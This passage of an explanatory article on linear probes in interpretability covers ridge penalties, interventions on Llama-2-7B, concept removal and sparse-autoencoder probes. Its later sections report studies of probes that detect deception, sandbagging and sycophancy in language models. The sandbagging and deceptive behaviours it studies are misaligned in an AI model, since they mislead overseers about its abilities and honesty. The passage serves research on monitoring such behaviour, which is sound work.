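| Informative | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.195 |
| Unrelated | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.001 |

Without a penalty, the useless direction gets five times the weight of the informative one, so the weight vector points mostly along the useless direction. That direction still barely affects the score, because its weight times its standard deviation is 0.01, compared with 0.4 for the informative direction. The penalty nearly eliminates the useless direction's weight and leaves the informative direction's weight almost unchanged.

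### Reading a birth year and changing it

Emneby and colleagues tested two models to see whether this matters. The first was a small four-layer transformer trained to predict the next symbol from a random process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends only on the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These probabilities can be calculated exactly, so the researchers knew what the model should output after an intervention. They trained probes to read the three probabilities from the activations, then changed the activations to move the probes' output to a chosen target.

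The probe without a penalty had a mean squared reading error of about 0.0001, compared with 0.004 for the ridge probe. But when the researchers used the probes to change the model's predictions, the probe without a penalty had almost no control over the output, with an error of 0.21 compared with 0.002 for the ridge probe. On sequences left out of the fitting, the probe without a penalty still read the probabilities about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe. Accurate reading on new data therefore does not guarantee that a probe's direction affects the model.

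One direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 92% of this probe's squared weight. Variation that small may be little more than rounding error, so the first test is an extreme case.

The second model was Llama-2-7B, a language model with 4,096 activations per token in each layer. The researchers gave it 8,000 prompts, each with a person's name followed by "was born in 19", and recorded the eighth layer's activations at the end of the name. The probes predicted the year of birth from these activations. The next token gives the decade, so the researchers averaged the digits 0 to 9, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

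For the intervention, they took one person as the base and another as the source. They replaced the base's position along a direction v, a vector of length 1, with the source's position:

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v.

If the model uses v to represent the birth year, its answer for the base person should move towards the source's decade. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the model's answer and the source's decade. For comparison, the researchers trained a third direction by gradient descent to minimize this loss.

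| Direction | Reading error on the fitted data | Intervention loss | Angle to the direction trained on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The researchers got a loss of 13.7 without intervening at all, so the probe that read the birth year best had no useful effect on Llama's answer. The other two directions roughly halved the loss. In this case, a test on new people would have revealed the problem. When the researchers held out a fifth of the data, the reading error of the probe without a penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

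The quiet directions might have changed the answer only in combination. To check, Emneby and colleagues searched all combinations of the 100 components with the largest weights for a direction that changed the answer, and found none. These components accounted for only 35% of the squared weight, so the search does not rule out an effect from the rest.

Even the ridge probe gave only partial control. The square root of the loss fell from 3.7 decades to 2.7, so the answers were usually still far from the source's decade. The researchers chose λ by trying about a dozen values and keeping the one with the lowest intervention loss. An auditor who copies this method needs to be able to change activations, not only record them. The experiments leave open whether choosing λ by how accurately the probe reads new data, the more common method, would work as well. They also cover only one language model.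 The theory applies to probes that predict a number by least squares, while most probes use logistic regression.

In Llama, increasing the penalty λ lowered the intervention loss at first, but the loss rose again when λ became too large. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, so the filter turns into the pattern. The paper's formula for chance covariances suggests why this can increase the loss. The largest principal component had a variance of 25,570, so its covariance with the birth year would typically be about 1.8 by chance alone. That is almost as large as 1.96, the maximum covariance for a direction with the ridge probe's variance of 3.8, even if it predicted the year perfectly. Chance therefore distorts the pattern most in high-variance directions, whereas it distorts the weights most in low-variance ones.

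### Encoded and used

A model encodes a property if a probe can read it from the activations, and uses the property if the model's output depends on it. Llama encodes and uses the birth year, since two of the three directions changed its answers. If the researchers had tested only the probe without a penalty, they might have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the birth year.

This makes it hard to interpret some negative results. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. Probes could read many facts about a puzzle, such as whether a Sudoku row breaks a rule, with about 90% accuracy. But removing the probes' directions affected performance about as much as removing random directions. Setting one whole state to zero at every step lowered the share of correct Sudoku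 cells by 19 percentage points, so the network did depend on that state. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that a probe shows which information is accessible but does not identify the mechanism. The network may not use the facts the probes read, or it may also store them along other directions, so removing the probes' directions has little effect.

Turning a model's activations toward a direction can also fail to improve its answers even when probes work on those activations. Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the activations that had led to the right answer for a question and subtracted half the average of those that had not. They then turned the activations at the end of the prompt to point in the resulting direction. With a separate direction for each question, the share of immediate answers that Llama got right rose from 46% to 85%. When they used the average of these directions for a whole task,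 the share stayed at 46%, although the probes had worked across whole tasks. The researchers had used the correct answers to sort the activations, so each question's direction may have contained part of its answer.

A direction that separates examples well can sometimes also steer the model more reliably. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat by adding the difference between the average activations for positive and negative examples to the model's activations. The effect was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along that vector. Seven types of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall, so a successful intervention does not show that its direction is the only one that represents the behaviour.

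Interventions can also make an unused direction look important. Emneby and colleagues cite earlier work showing that pushing activations to values they never normally take can trigger otherwise unused parts of a network. They reduced this risk in Llama by copying values from other people's prompts, but combining a value from one person's prompt with the remaining activations from another's can still produce an unusual vector.

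### Removing a direction

An auditor can test whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations and running the rest of the network. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain why the choice of direction decides whether this works. A removal along one direction has the form

h′ = h − (g·h) r, with g·r = 1,

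where g measures how much to remove and r is the direction in which to remove it. If c is the property, the covariance that remains is

Cov(h′, c) = Cov(h, c) − (g·Cov(h, c)) r.

A linear probe can get information about c only from this covariance. The covariance is zero only if r is parallel to the pattern, Cov(h, c). Removing the weight vector instead leaves some covariance, unless the weights and the pattern are parallel.

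In the earlier example, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s and d are each 1 or −1. The weights are (1, −1), but the pattern is (1, 0).

| Removal | New activations | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Project out the weights | ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2) | s/2 + d in both |
| Project out the pattern | (0, x₂) | 0 and d |
| Subtract the probe's reading along the pattern | (x₂, x₂) | d in both |

After the first removal, the old probe always outputs 0, but a later layer could still recover s exactly because s/2 + d has a different value in each of the four cases. Even a new linear probe with a threshold of 1 would be right 75% of the time. The other two removals eliminate s completely. The last row shows LEACE, which uses the weights to determine how much to remove and the pattern to determine where.

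Removing the pattern does not always remove all the information about the background. Suppose two activations have the same sign in pictures with a water background and opposite signs in pictures with a land background, and each is positive half the time on either background. Each activation then has the same average for both backgrounds, so the difference of averages is zero and no linear probe can tell the backgrounds apart. But the product of the two activations is always positive for water and negative for land.

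Fel and colleagues found nonlinear information of this kind in a test on bird pictures. Every waterbird in the training pictures had a water background and every landbird a land background, so a classifier could learn the background instead of the bird. The researchers used LEACE to remove the background from a middle layer of the image network DINOv2 and trained the network with the removal in place. In that layer, the original background direction then had an AUROC of 0.44 and a newly trained linear probe reached 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still exceeded 0.98. Linear probes could detect the background again two layers later, because the layers in between had converted the nonlinear information back into a linear form.

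If a linear probe fails after a concept has been removed, an auditor should also try a nonlinear probe and probes in later layers. If the network keeps training, the auditor should also retrain the original probe, because the concept's direction can change. When Fel and colleagues penalised a classifier for depending on a fixed background direction, the network came to encode the background along a different one.

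They also compared directions for this penalty while keeping the lower network unchanged. The test had four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. Accuracy in the worst group was about 90% with the difference of averages and about 80% with a logistic probe's weights. For the difference of averages, the researchers had pasted the same 64 birds onto both backgrounds. Matched pairs like these cancel much of the unrelated variation that can distort a pattern. An auditor of a language model can similarly change one fact in an otherwise identical text.

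### Reading the weights through words and features

A language model's last layer has a weight vector for each token in its vocabulary. A method called the logit lens scores each token by taking the dot product of its vector with any direction in activation space, and the highest-scoring tokens sometimes suggest what the direction represents.

Nikankin and colleagues applied the method to linear probes for important reasoning steps and found no meaningful words in any layer of any model they tested. In one layer, the highest-scoring tokens included "Haarlem", "Hughes" and "Cartoon". They suggest that the probes do not use directions that correspond to words. The vocabulary may have no word for the importance of a step in a proof.

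The method also treats the probe's weights as a pattern, although they are a filter. Applying the logit lens to the pattern itself would be a fairer test. But the lens skips all the layers between the probe and the output, so even the right direction might produce meaningless words.

Researchers can also train a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of on raw activations. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues did this for sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B and 9B. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For each feature, they gave the probe its highest and its average activation in the text. Most weights were close to zero, but a few were far larger. Probes trained on raw activations had no such outliers.

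The outliers give an auditor a short list of features to examine. O'Brien and colleagues also state that larger weights correspond to more important features, but this does not follow. As in any linear rule, a feature with a large weight may be a suppressor or too rare to affect most of the readings.

They converted the feature weights back into weights on individual neurons, selected about 3% of the neurons and retrained only those. Gemma-2-2B's share of sycophantic answers fell from 91% to 50% on a set of questions about language technology, but rose from 50% to 80% on political questions. Since each question had two possible answers, 50% could also mean that the model was choosing at random. Neurons selected with the raw probe also reduced the share on the language technology questions to 50%, so the outliers were not necessary for that result. The study did not include a baseline with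 randomly selected neurons, which would show whether either probe had found the right ones.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder provides a filter for each feature, and its decoder provides a pattern. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend using the encoder to detect a property and the decoder to change how a network uses it.

### Choosing directions that carry over

Yoo and Skapars tried to improve their deception probe by choosing which principal components it could use. They started with the 100 components along which activations varied most in the role-playing data. To see how much this approach could help, they added one component at a time, choosing the one that most improved results on the new dataset. They trained the weights only on the role-playing data.

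An average of 8 to 15 components was enough. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. These figures are an upper limit on what an auditor could expect, because the researchers chose the components using labelled examples of the new kinds of deception, which an auditor looking for an unknown kind would not have.

The original probe's weights did not help find the right components. Yoo and Skapars ranked the components by the size of their weights multiplied by their standard deviations, then trained new probes on the highest-ranked ones. The new probes carried over to the new datasets only about as well as the original. Choosing the components with the largest variance did not work on the two harder datasets either.

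Yoo and Skapars then tried a method that needs no examples of the new kinds of deception. For each component, they showed a language model the eight role-playing responses with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the difference and rated how likely it was to apply to other situations. They kept the 19 components that received the highest rating given in each of two runs.

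With these components, the AUROC rose to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, which is 78% of the possible improvement, but only to 0.662 on sandbagging, which is 25%. The descriptions contained some useful information about which components would carry over. But the researchers did not compare the selection with random sets of 19 components, so part of the gain may come from using fewer components. They also did not remove the selected components from the running model to test whether it uses them when it deceives.
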